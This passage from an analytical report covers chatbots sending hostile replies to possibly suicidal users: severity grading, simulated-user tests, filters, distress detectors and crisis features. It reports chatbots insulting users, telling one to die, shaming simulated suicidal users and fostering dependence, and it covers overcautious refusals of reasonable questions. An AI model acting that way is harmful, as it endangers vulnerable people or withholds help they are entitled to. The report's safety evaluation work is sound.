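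However, a crisis can itself prompt people to use their phones. In the Innsbruck study, 82.9% of patients were alone when the thought of suicide first came to them, but 76.8% had some contact with another person before the attempt, mostly by telephone. Some people would now turn to a chatbot instead. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation, so many people do write to chatbots when they are suicidal. Hostile replies therefore probably reach someone in an acute crisis far more often than once in 640 years, but less often than the five times a year that they would follow a message with any sign of ideation. If hostile replies are more likely in such conversations, even five a year could be too low.

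The short interval also means that if a hostile message did start or deepen a crisis, friends, family and the company might have only minutes to respond.

### Nobody can reliably pick out the people who would be harmed

Research on predicting suicide suggests that a company would struggle to identify the few recipients who are in real danger. Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies that had followed people over time. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, they found that any single risk factor predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years. The article adds that no therapist would rely on one or two factors alone, so these results do not show that a clinician's overall judgment is worthless.

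Statistical models that combine many factors still predict suicide poorly, mainly because it is rare. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a review in which, for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The people a model flags can have a raised risk even though nearly all of them will not die that way.

Even suicidal thoughts, the warning sign a chatbot is most likely to encounter, only weakly predict who will die by suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes two meta-analyses of psychiatric patients in which the odds ratio linking suicidal thoughts to later suicide was below 3. Another meta-analysis, of patients with mood disorders, found an odds ratio of 1.49 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.42), so the link could have been due to chance. These were all psychiatric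 patients, whose risk is high even without such thoughts, and the link may be stronger in the general population.

The details of a person's suicidal thoughts help only a little in predicting a suicide attempt. *Examining the predictive utility of suicidal ideation characteristics* found that the frequency, duration and intensity of these thoughts did not predict an attempt within three weeks. Difficulty controlling the thoughts did (odds ratio 1.80), but after six months that association had disappeared, or reversed when adjusted for earlier attempts.

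Average rates can help estimate how many people a hostile message might harm, but not which people. If a company reviews a hostile conversation and finds no sign of distress in the user's messages, it has learned very little about whether that user was at risk.

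## How should a hostile message be graded for severity?

A company that discovers a hostile message rarely knows how vulnerable the reader was or what happened to them afterwards, but it still has to decide how urgently to respond. Many organisations use *severity tiers*, grades that determine how fast and how strongly they respond to a failure. They can grade a failure by the harm it did or by the harm it could have done. The Gemini message gets very different grades under these two methods, because its reader had a few bad days but a reader in crisis might have died.

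### What happened, or what could have happened

Hospitals use both methods. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to grade the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about potential harm. If a failure could have caused serious injury but as far as anyone knows did not, staff call it a *near miss* and record it as having caused no harm. Psychological harm is low if the distress is unlikely to disrupt normal activities for more than a few days, moderate if it lasts longer or needs a course of treatment, and severe if the effects last more than six months. Vidhay Reddy's racing heart and poor sleep would probably count as low harm.

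This method keeps guesswork out of the records, but it relies on somebody finding out what happened to the patient, and a chatbot company may not even know the user's name. NHS staff select "no harm" when they are unaware of any, and a company that followed the same rule would record almost every hostile message as harmless. Psychological harm is hard to grade even when staff can see the patient. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)*, a statistical report on about 800,000 incidents, leaves out the psychological grades because the analysts had little confidence in them.

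The alternative is to grade potential harm. The *Safety assessment code matrix* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, tells staff to grade a near miss by a reasonable worst case. An interrupted suicide attempt, for example, is graded catastrophic because the patient could have died. Staff then combine severity with the likely frequency of such events to get a score from 1 to 3. The matrix originated at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose National Center for Patient Safety gives near misses the same scrutiny as events that injured someone. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating hospital incidents, argues that this scrutiny lets hospitals fix problems before anyone gets hurt. It estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the injuries they precede.

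Under the matrix, staff grade events that did cause harm by the patient's actual condition, so a hostile message that upset its reader for two days would be minor. The same message to a reader who was unaffected would be a near miss with a catastrophic worst case. The medication-error index from NCC MERP (2022), an American council, has categories from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. The index counts emotional harm, but its mildest category of harm requires some intervention. Several days of distress without treatment would fit neither that category nor the ones for harmless errors.

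A company can avoid both problems by grading every message on its potential and recording any known outcome separately.

### How a known outcome distorts the grade

People who know how an event ended find it hard to ignore the ending. *Hindsight bias* makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and *outcome bias* makes the same decision look worse after a bad result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment on outcome bias with 692 people instead of the original 20, and found the bias again.

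Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested how an incident's outcome affects its investigation. They asked 212 people to read about three hospital incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 4.73 when the patient died. They also chose more punitive recommendations after a death (67, against 42). The 41 participants with expertise in patient safety were less biased, but the outcome still influenced them.

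Hindsight bias can also make a dangerous event look harmless. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case and later told them it had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Doctors who learned that nothing had happened came to see the original treatment plan far more favourably. These results are preliminary and come from ten participants. They fit the argument of Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because managers tend to treat a near miss as a success.

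What happens to the user afterward can make a message look more or less severe without changing what the chatbot wrote. If a programmer had died by suicide an hour after Yuanbao called a coding request stupid, the insult would look lethal, even if it had nothing to do with the death. The Gemini message can look like a curiosity because Reddy recovered.

### Labels and scales already in use

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI failures into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it could have. *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* classifies the coding insult as an incident because the malfunction "directly led to harm to a person", and lists the harm as psychological. A second entry, *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, also lists a violation of the user's rights.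 An AI system generated the reasoning in both entries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

Under these labels, an insult can at least count as a real harm. But neither entry records how serious the harm was, so the label alone would not distinguish a rude remark about code from a message that preceded a death.

Microsoft's content filter for developers grades a message by its wording. It sorts text into four categories, including hate and self-harm, and rates the severity in each as safe, low, medium or high. In Microsoft's examples, a plain insult is low, an insult that urges suicide is medium, and text that glorifies suicide or gives instructions for it is high. By default, Microsoft filters text from the models in its catalogue at medium severity and above, so a plain insult would get through.

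This scale is quick to apply and needs no information about the user, but it does not account for who is speaking to whom. The medium level for self-harm includes both bullying that promotes self-harm and a person's own wish to die, so a chatbot telling a user to die could get the same grade as a user saying they want to die. The scale also does not measure how often a chatbot repeats a message or how many people receive it.

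The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians and researchers use widely, grades the person rather than the message. An interviewer asks about increasingly serious thoughts, from a wish to be dead, to active thoughts of suicide, to a specific plan the person intends to carry out. Separate questions cover past attempts and preparations. The scale helps to distinguish among users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts or behavior, but it cannot grade anyone who has not been asked these questions.

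### Two tests with simulated users

Two recent evaluations grade whole conversations with users in distress. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play six characters aged 13 to 68. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Every version held ten conversations of 20 turns with each of eight chatbots, 960 in total. A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, taking the place of human contact and shaming the user.

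The chatbots included the companion app Replika and three Character.AI characters. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful flags and the average number of shaming flags per conversation.

| Chatbot | Five or more harmful flags | Shaming, user with suicidal thoughts | Shaming, user with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 4.60 | 1.22 |
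| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hostility was a poor guide to danger in these conversations. Best Friend almost never shamed anyone, yet with users who had a plan it averaged 21.2 harmful flags per conversation, slightly more than the Bully's 19.7. Across the four companion chatbots, shaming was less common with users who had a plan than with other users, while validation of harmful beliefs was more common. A scheme that graded only tone would therefore have rated the conversations with users who had a plan as less severe. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of its conversations, but recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply.

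The Therapist's figures are more relevant to unexpected abuse, because nobody chooses a therapist character to insult them. In one conversation, a simulated middle-aged man said he was tired of being a burden, and the Therapist scoffed at him and blamed him for his family's troubles.

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude shamed no one in the test, but a test of this size could easily miss a fault as rare as the one behind the Gemini message. If each conversation contained 20 replies, the three chatbots produced 7,200 replies in total, and finding no shaming in that many is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 2,400.

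The exact percentages also depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm but not GPT-5.4's flags, and only four of them accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care". That behaviour accounts for about 30% of the flags companion chatbots received with users who had a plan. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 might also have been biased towards GPT-5.5.

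In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues covered more kinds of vulnerability. They combined five, such as depression and psychosis, with six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. They tested each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

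Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users without a vulnerability received less concerning replies. Scores also depended on the user's intention. For example, chatbots generally behaved well with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but less well when those users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky action. Scores rose as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, scores stayed about 0.4 points lower over the next five turns.

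These findings show that chatbots behave worse with some vulnerable users, but not that the same message harms those users more, which a severity grade needs to take into account. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, and a conversation ended once they succeeded, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the automated scores against the ratings of 27 clinicians, who rated 488 exchanges. A clinician's ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's and at 0.41 with another clinician's. The model was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians do not agree closely about how concerning a reply is. A company that simply asks staff how serious a message seems can expect similar disagreement.

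Simulated users cannot feel worse after a conversation, stop confiding in a friend or attempt suicide. They also keep typing after an insult that might make a real person leave. In both tests, the characters revealed their vulnerability in their messages, so neither test included, for example, a suicidal student who asks only about homework.

### A proposed scheme

The scheme below is an untested proposal. It has four tiers, with tier 4 the most serious. The content of the message sets the starting tier, and if the content fits several descriptions, the most serious one counts. Persistence, reach and the user's known state can then raise the tier.

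| Axis | What the reviewer finds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An insult | Start at tier 1 |
| Content | A threat, or degradation such as calling the user worthless or a burden | Start at tier 2 |
| Content | An instruction to die, or a claim that the user's death would be a good thing | Start at tier 3 |
| Content | Practical help with suicide or self-harm | Start at tier 4 |
| Known state | Suicidal thoughts or recent self-harm | Add 1 |
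| Known state | A plan, an intention to act or an attempt under way | Go to tier 4 |
| Persistence | The chatbot repeats the abuse or encouragement | Add 1 |
| Reach | The same fault affects 50 to 999 users | Add 1 |
| Reach | The same fault affects 1,000 users or more | Add 2 |

Grading should start with the message's content, because the company always has the message, even when it knows nothing about the user. Degradation, such as calling someone a burden, ranks above a plain insult because it attacks the user's worth and because believing oneself a burden is linked to suicidal thoughts. "Go and die" and the gentler claim that a user's family would be better off without them share a tier, because no study shows which does more harm. Practical help with suicide ranks highest because it can make an attempt possible, and because the most direct evidence on suicide contagion concerns information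 about methods.

The user's known state raises the grade because a message that deepens someone's wish to die is more dangerous if they are already close to acting on it. Like the Columbia scale, the scheme treats a plan or an intention to act as more serious than thoughts alone. If the user has a plan, even an insult is graded tier 4, since a suicidal crisis can last only minutes and contempt could end the user's attempt to get help. An unknown state neither raises nor lowers the grade.

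Persistence adds a tier because heavier bullying goes with more suicidal ideation, and because repetition suggests that the fault is still active.

Reach does not make any single message more dangerous, but it makes it more likely that a vulnerable person received one. If 5.3% of recipients have had serious suicidal thoughts in the past year, as in the earlier risk estimate, the chance that at least one of 50 belongs to that group is

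1 − 0.947⁵⁰ ≈ 93%.

A group of 1,000 recipients would include about 53 such people. Reach therefore has much the same role here as probability has in the hospital matrix.

The size of each step is a matter of judgment. Adding the steps up assumes, for example, that persistence matters as much as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and no evidence supports that. The descriptions are concrete because raters tend to agree more about facts, such as whether a message tells the user to die, than about overall impressions. Before relying on the scheme, a company should have several reviewers grade the same messages independently and check how often they agree.

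New information about any of the four axes can change the grade, but the outcome for the user, good or bad, cannot. For example, a complaint might reveal that the user was suicidal when the message arrived, which would raise the tier. If a user later died, the company would still need to respond urgently, but it should record the death separately so that a mild message is not regraded as severe in hindsight.

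### Five graded cases

| Case | Content | Known state | Persistence | Reach | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao's insults over a coding request | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini's message during homework | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The same message after the user discloses suicidal thoughts | 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One plain insult, sent once to each of 5,000 users | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 3 |
| Weeks of gentle encouragement to die | 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 4 |

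A single insult about code would be tier 1, but Yuanbao produced two within two hours. The Gemini message is tier 3 regardless of Reddy's state of mind. In the next case, the disclosure makes the same message more urgent.

The grade for the insult sent to 5,000 users is the most debatable. If the insult raised each user's risk as much as news of a celebrity's suicide appears to, it would add about half a suicide attempt in total, and a plain insult probably raises risk less. But a fault that has reached thousands of people may reach thousands more before anyone fixes it, which is a reason to treat it as seriously as a single, much crueller message.

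The last case would be tier 4 even if the user had never mentioned suicide, because persistent encouragement adds a tier by itself.

### When the user's state is unknown

The user's state will usually be unknown. Assuming the worst about every reader would put every message in tier 4, because almost any unkind sentence could trigger a crisis in somebody. The starting tiers are therefore a compromise, based on the assumption that the reader could have suicidal thoughts but not that the reader is about to act on them.

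Under this compromise, two people in equal danger can receive the same message, and the one who has told the chatbot about the danger gets a faster response. This puts people who hide their suicidal thoughts at a disadvantage. It affects them least when the message is an instruction to die, which starts at tier 3 whatever the user has disclosed, and most when the message is insulting or degrading, which could stay at tier 1 or 2 even if the reader was in crisis.

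### Rare abuse and commoner harms

A high grade for a rare but shocking message could also divert staff from less obvious failures that affect far more people. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) describe one such failure in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, and to assess its 829 replies. The model became less likely to invite the clients to keep talking as they revealed more risk factors for suicide. Judd and colleagues warn that users could feel dismissed or abandoned, although the study covers only one model and did not measure the effect on real users.

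Such failures could easily do more harm in total than abuse does. At the rates OpenAI published in 2025, about a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose each receives one dismissive reply a week that does a thousandth of the harm of an average hostile message. Those 55 million replies a year would do as much harm as 55,000 hostile messages, six times the 9,100 assumed earlier for a chatbot of that size. Their frequency and harm are invented, but the example shows why the grade of a single message is a bad basis for a budget.

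Reviewing hostile messages need not take much work. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that hospitals review common types of near miss in groups, looking for shared causes. A chatbot company could do the same with tier 1 and tier 2 messages and reserve individual investigations for the higher tiers. It should use the tiers to decide which failure to deal with first, but divide its safety budget according to the total harm it expects from each kind of failure.

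## Which safeguards are worth their cost?

The downside of a safeguard depends largely on what happens when it is wrong. An output filter checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it, so a false alarm only means the user gets a different reply. A distress detector looks for signs of crisis in what the user writes, and a false alarm could lead a company to warn a man's mother that he may be suicidal when he isn't. Both look for something rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

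### What an output filter costs

Suppose that 100 of 10 billion replies are hostile, the rate assumed in the earlier risk estimate. A filter that catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise a million false alarms, more than 10,000 for every hostile reply it catches. The filter is still practical because the software can discard each flagged reply unread and generate another. Users wait slightly longer for those replies, and the company generates 0.01% more text.

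Checking every reply costs more than replacing the false alarms. If a check costs a thousandth of a cent and a new reply costs a tenth of a cent (both invented prices), the 10 billion checks cost $100,000 and the million replacements cost $1,000. At ChatGPT's volume, the checks would cost about $9 million a year. The earlier estimate was 0.8 to 6 added suicide attempts a year, depending on the relative risk, so the filter would cost roughly $1.6 million to $12 million per attempt prevented. A company that already filters replies for other reasons would pay far less, because it would only have to add hostility to the things its filter checks for.

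The software has to check the replacement too, because anything in the conversation that made abuse more likely is still there and may make the second draft hostile as well. After a few failed drafts, the software can show a fixed message instead. An error notice would be enough for a homework question, but someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts needs a kind reply and a way to reach help.

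Most chatbots *stream* their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the whole reply is more accurate but slower. At 50 words a second, for example, a 300-word reply would appear after six seconds instead of almost immediately. Holding back only the latest 50 words would shorten the wait to one second and still let the filter check most sentences before they appear, but the filter could miss abuse that becomes clear only from the whole reply. Removing text after it has appeared is a poor substitute, because the user may have already read it.

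### How often a distress detector is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of messages that show signs of crisis, then

share of flags that are right = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which is 500 in every million. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 475 of those 500. It would also flag about 1,000 of the other 999,500 messages, so only about one in three flags would be correct.

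At 17.5 billion messages a week, this detector would flag about 26 million. If each flag took one minute to review, reviewing them all would require nearly 11,000 people working full-time. A company could not have people read every flag, so it would have to either act automatically or send reviewers only the most alarming cases.

Real detectors may do worse. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on 1,800 messages written by language models, half of which described a crisis. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the results.

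| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right if 2% of messages show a crisis | If 0.05% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis detector | 99.0% | 99.2% | 72% | 6% |
| OpenAI's general moderation tool | 41.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 17% |
| NVIDIA's general moderation tool | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6% | 0.2% |

Verily, a health technology company, employs most of the researchers. Verily's detector missed almost no crises, but if 0.05% of messages involved a crisis, about 16 of every 17 flags would be false. OpenAI's tool missed more than half of the crises, partly because the test included problems such as neglect, which the general tools do not fully cover. OpenAI's tool raised only one false alarm in 900 harmless messages, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.6%, in which case only about 3% of its flags would be right at the same prevalence.

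*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a detector of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found them in six. The detector had flagged all six and five others, so six of its 11 flags were right. With only six cases, the true share of such conversations it catches could be as low as 54%. Signs of crisis were also unusually common among Ash's users, appearing in 1% of these conversations. If they had appeared in only 0.05%, about one flag in 18 would have been right.

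Whether one in three is good enough depends on what the company does with the flag. Showing a helpline number to two people who don't need it for each person who does causes little harm. Alerting two families needlessly for each real case causes much more, though human review can reduce the number of false alerts. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real cases in the example above, about 100 false alarms and 451 real cases would remain, and 82% of the alerts would be right. But missed cases would rise from 25 to 49.

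### Training and context

No single safeguard has to catch every case. In 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that its safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them, Ash gave the user crisis resources anyway, because its makers had trained it to.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in real use. Clinicians who rated replies in difficult conversations about these subjects found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%.

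OpenAI did not publish how often replies in real use had fallen short before, so the 65% reduction cannot be converted into a number of people. The standard is also open to dispute, because clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each had rejected half of the replies at random. A model that meets OpenAI's standard may therefore still give replies that many clinicians would reject.

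The same update did much less about hostility. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on its test for signs of psychosis, mania or delusion. On its test for threatening harassment, they rose only from 65% to 71%, the lowest of the updated model's 13 scores. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores do not mean that 29% of ordinary replies are threatening, and they do not measure how often abuse appears unprompted. Still, the results suggest that training a model to respond well to distress does not automatically prevent abuse.

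Longer conversations are harder for models than single messages. Anthropic reports that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, responded appropriately to nearly 99% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% and 78% of scenarios with several exchanges. One difficulty is that a message's meaning can depend on something the user wrote much earlier. A user of Ash invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react.

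In May 2026 OpenAI described *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation raises a serious safety concern. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only if they become relevant to another such concern. In OpenAI's internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe replies increased by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

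The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later conversations, and the user might not know why. Users had no clear preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the main drawback is that the company keeps a sensitive record.

### Helplines and trusted contacts

When a detector finds signs of crisis, most large chatbots show the user where to get help. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a separate detection system displays a banner with helplines and a link to a tool for writing a personal safety plan. Users can dismiss the banner, and it does not return for about two hours. Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson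 (2026) describe a Gemini feature from April 2026 that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. Unlike Claude's banner, it stays visible for the rest of the conversation. They report no results for it.

Research suggests that showing people a helpline often doesn't change what they do. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, summarise earlier research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its details while searching online about suicide. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. People with the most severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to accept help. Still, a banner costs so little that it can be worthwhile even if few people call, provided somebody answers. Google's charitable arm has promised $30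 million over three years to expand crisis lines.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more intrusive measure, which OpenAI launched in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
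3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The notice contains no part of the conversation.

OpenAI admits that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through. An hour is quick for human review, but a suicidal crisis can last only minutes, so the feature is more likely to help someone whose risk builds up over days. The warning in step 2 could help sooner if it prompts the user to contact the person directly.

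ChatGPT's crisis contact feature can only help people who have set it up. When an NPR reporter and producer tried to find it in September for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user and at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" but gave no figures. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist, told NPR that members of the peer support groups she runs had wanted a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because they often believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore miss some of the people who most need it.

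### Protections for teenagers

According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive an alert if a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. People review every flagged chat first, and they alert the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem to be in imminent danger. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. A false alarm could send an emergency crew to someone who was only quoting a song.

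OpenAI also alerts parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, points out that nobody outside the company knows how many families have linked their accounts or how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. Google limits what Gemini may do with minors, for example by preventing it from claiming to be human or simulating intimacy. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

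Character.AI already showed a link to a suicide helpline when a conversation touched on self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It then went further than other companies by announcing an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports. This prevents long, harmful relationships with chatbots on that platform, at least for teenagers whom the age checks identify, but it also removes any benefit they got from the chats. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced in October that it had filed for bankruptcy to find a buyer and that the platform was still running.

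### When users decline help

Nepal and colleagues tested what happens after a chatbot recommends outside help and the user refuses. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each began with a message expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The simulated user declined every recommendation, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

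Every chatbot recommended help, almost always in its first reply. They differed widely in whether they kept recommending it after the user refused. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows four of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Asked about safety, in replies to refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
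|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Persistence in recommending help is a poor measure of quality on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 often asked about safety but didn't keep recommending help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage the kind of dependence that the lawsuits describe. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked why the user didn't want it, although people who train laypeople in suicide prevention consider this an important step.

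Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of successive model versions, and in every pair the newer one gave up sooner. They could not explain why. They also do not know how persistent a chatbot should be, because the replies did not affect any real person's behaviour. They tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, which may partly explain why Common Sense Media (2026) found that an earlier version of the Claude app kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back.

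### The case against heavy safeguards

Safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. When a user discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot gives a stock refusal or ends the conversation, the user may feel rejected, as they would by a dismissive clinician. Some respondents to the survey by Chandra and colleagues complained of refusals to help. Meta now tries to make its chatbot acknowledge teenagers' feelings and avoid shutting the conversation down too abruptly.

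Caution can also make a chatbot unhelpful. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash and several general chatbots on 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 models always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, while Ash did so only about 5% of the time. Ash was much less likely than the other chatbots to produce harmful content overall, but someone with a reasonable question about suicide would usually have had to look elsewhere. The trade-off may not have to be this severe. Anthropic reports that its models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on the subject, though it wrote the test requests itself.

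Monitoring may do more harm than clumsy refusals if it discourages people from disclosing suicidal thoughts at all. People who confide in a chatbot but not in a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may hide their thoughts from the chatbot too if they expect it to alert someone.

Suppose that an ordinary supportive reply helps a share *r* of those who disclose suicidal thoughts, and that alerts help a further share *a* but deter a share *d* from disclosing. Without alerts, the chatbot helps *r* of them. With alerts, it helps (1 − *d*)(*r* + *a*), so alerts do more good than harm only if

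*d* < *a* ÷ (*r* + *a*).

If supportive replies help 5% of users and alerts help a further 1%, alerts make matters worse once they deter more than one person in six. If alerts help a further 5%, they are worthwhile until they deter half. None of these shares is known, and the formula leaves out the distress that false alarms cause. But it supports opt-in alerts such as Trusted Contact over compulsory ones, because people who would be deterred can leave the feature off.

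The value of *r* may not be small. Stamatis and colleagues cite early evidence that chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and distress. They also found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had failed to give the user crisis resources, yet one of those users wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. One message of thanks does not prove that the chatbot prevented anything, and users can feel grateful for a relationship that harms them. But the message shows why a safeguard that ended every such conversation could do harm.

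### Matching the safeguard to the failure

| Safeguard | Against an isolated hostile output | Against a sustained harmful exchange | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes it rarer | Useful, but less reliable in long conversations | Unnecessary refusals |
| Output filter | Can stop it before the user reads it | Weak, because each reply can look harmless | Checking every reply, and a short delay |
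| Context from earlier messages | Could make the filter stricter for users known to be at risk | Can reveal a danger that builds up slowly | A sensitive record |
| Crisis resources | May help afterwards | May help, if the user accepts them | Irrelevant banners |
| Human review and alerts | Usually too late | May bring in someone who can help | Lost privacy and fewer disclosures |

A distress detector does little to protect users from a one-off abusive message, because most vulnerable users will have shown no signs of distress for it to detect. An output filter protects all users equally, including those who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

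The priorities are almost reversed for sustained harmful exchanges. A filter that checked one reply at a time would have passed the chatbot's invitation to Sewell Setzer to come home. A safeguard would have had to consider the months before that message to recognise the danger, and the chatbot would have had to respond in a way that led him to another person to do any good. Most of the money spent on this problem should therefore go to training, use of context and help that users are willing to accept, even though these are harder to test than a filter and their mistakes have worse consequences.

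## What should a company do after a hostile message?

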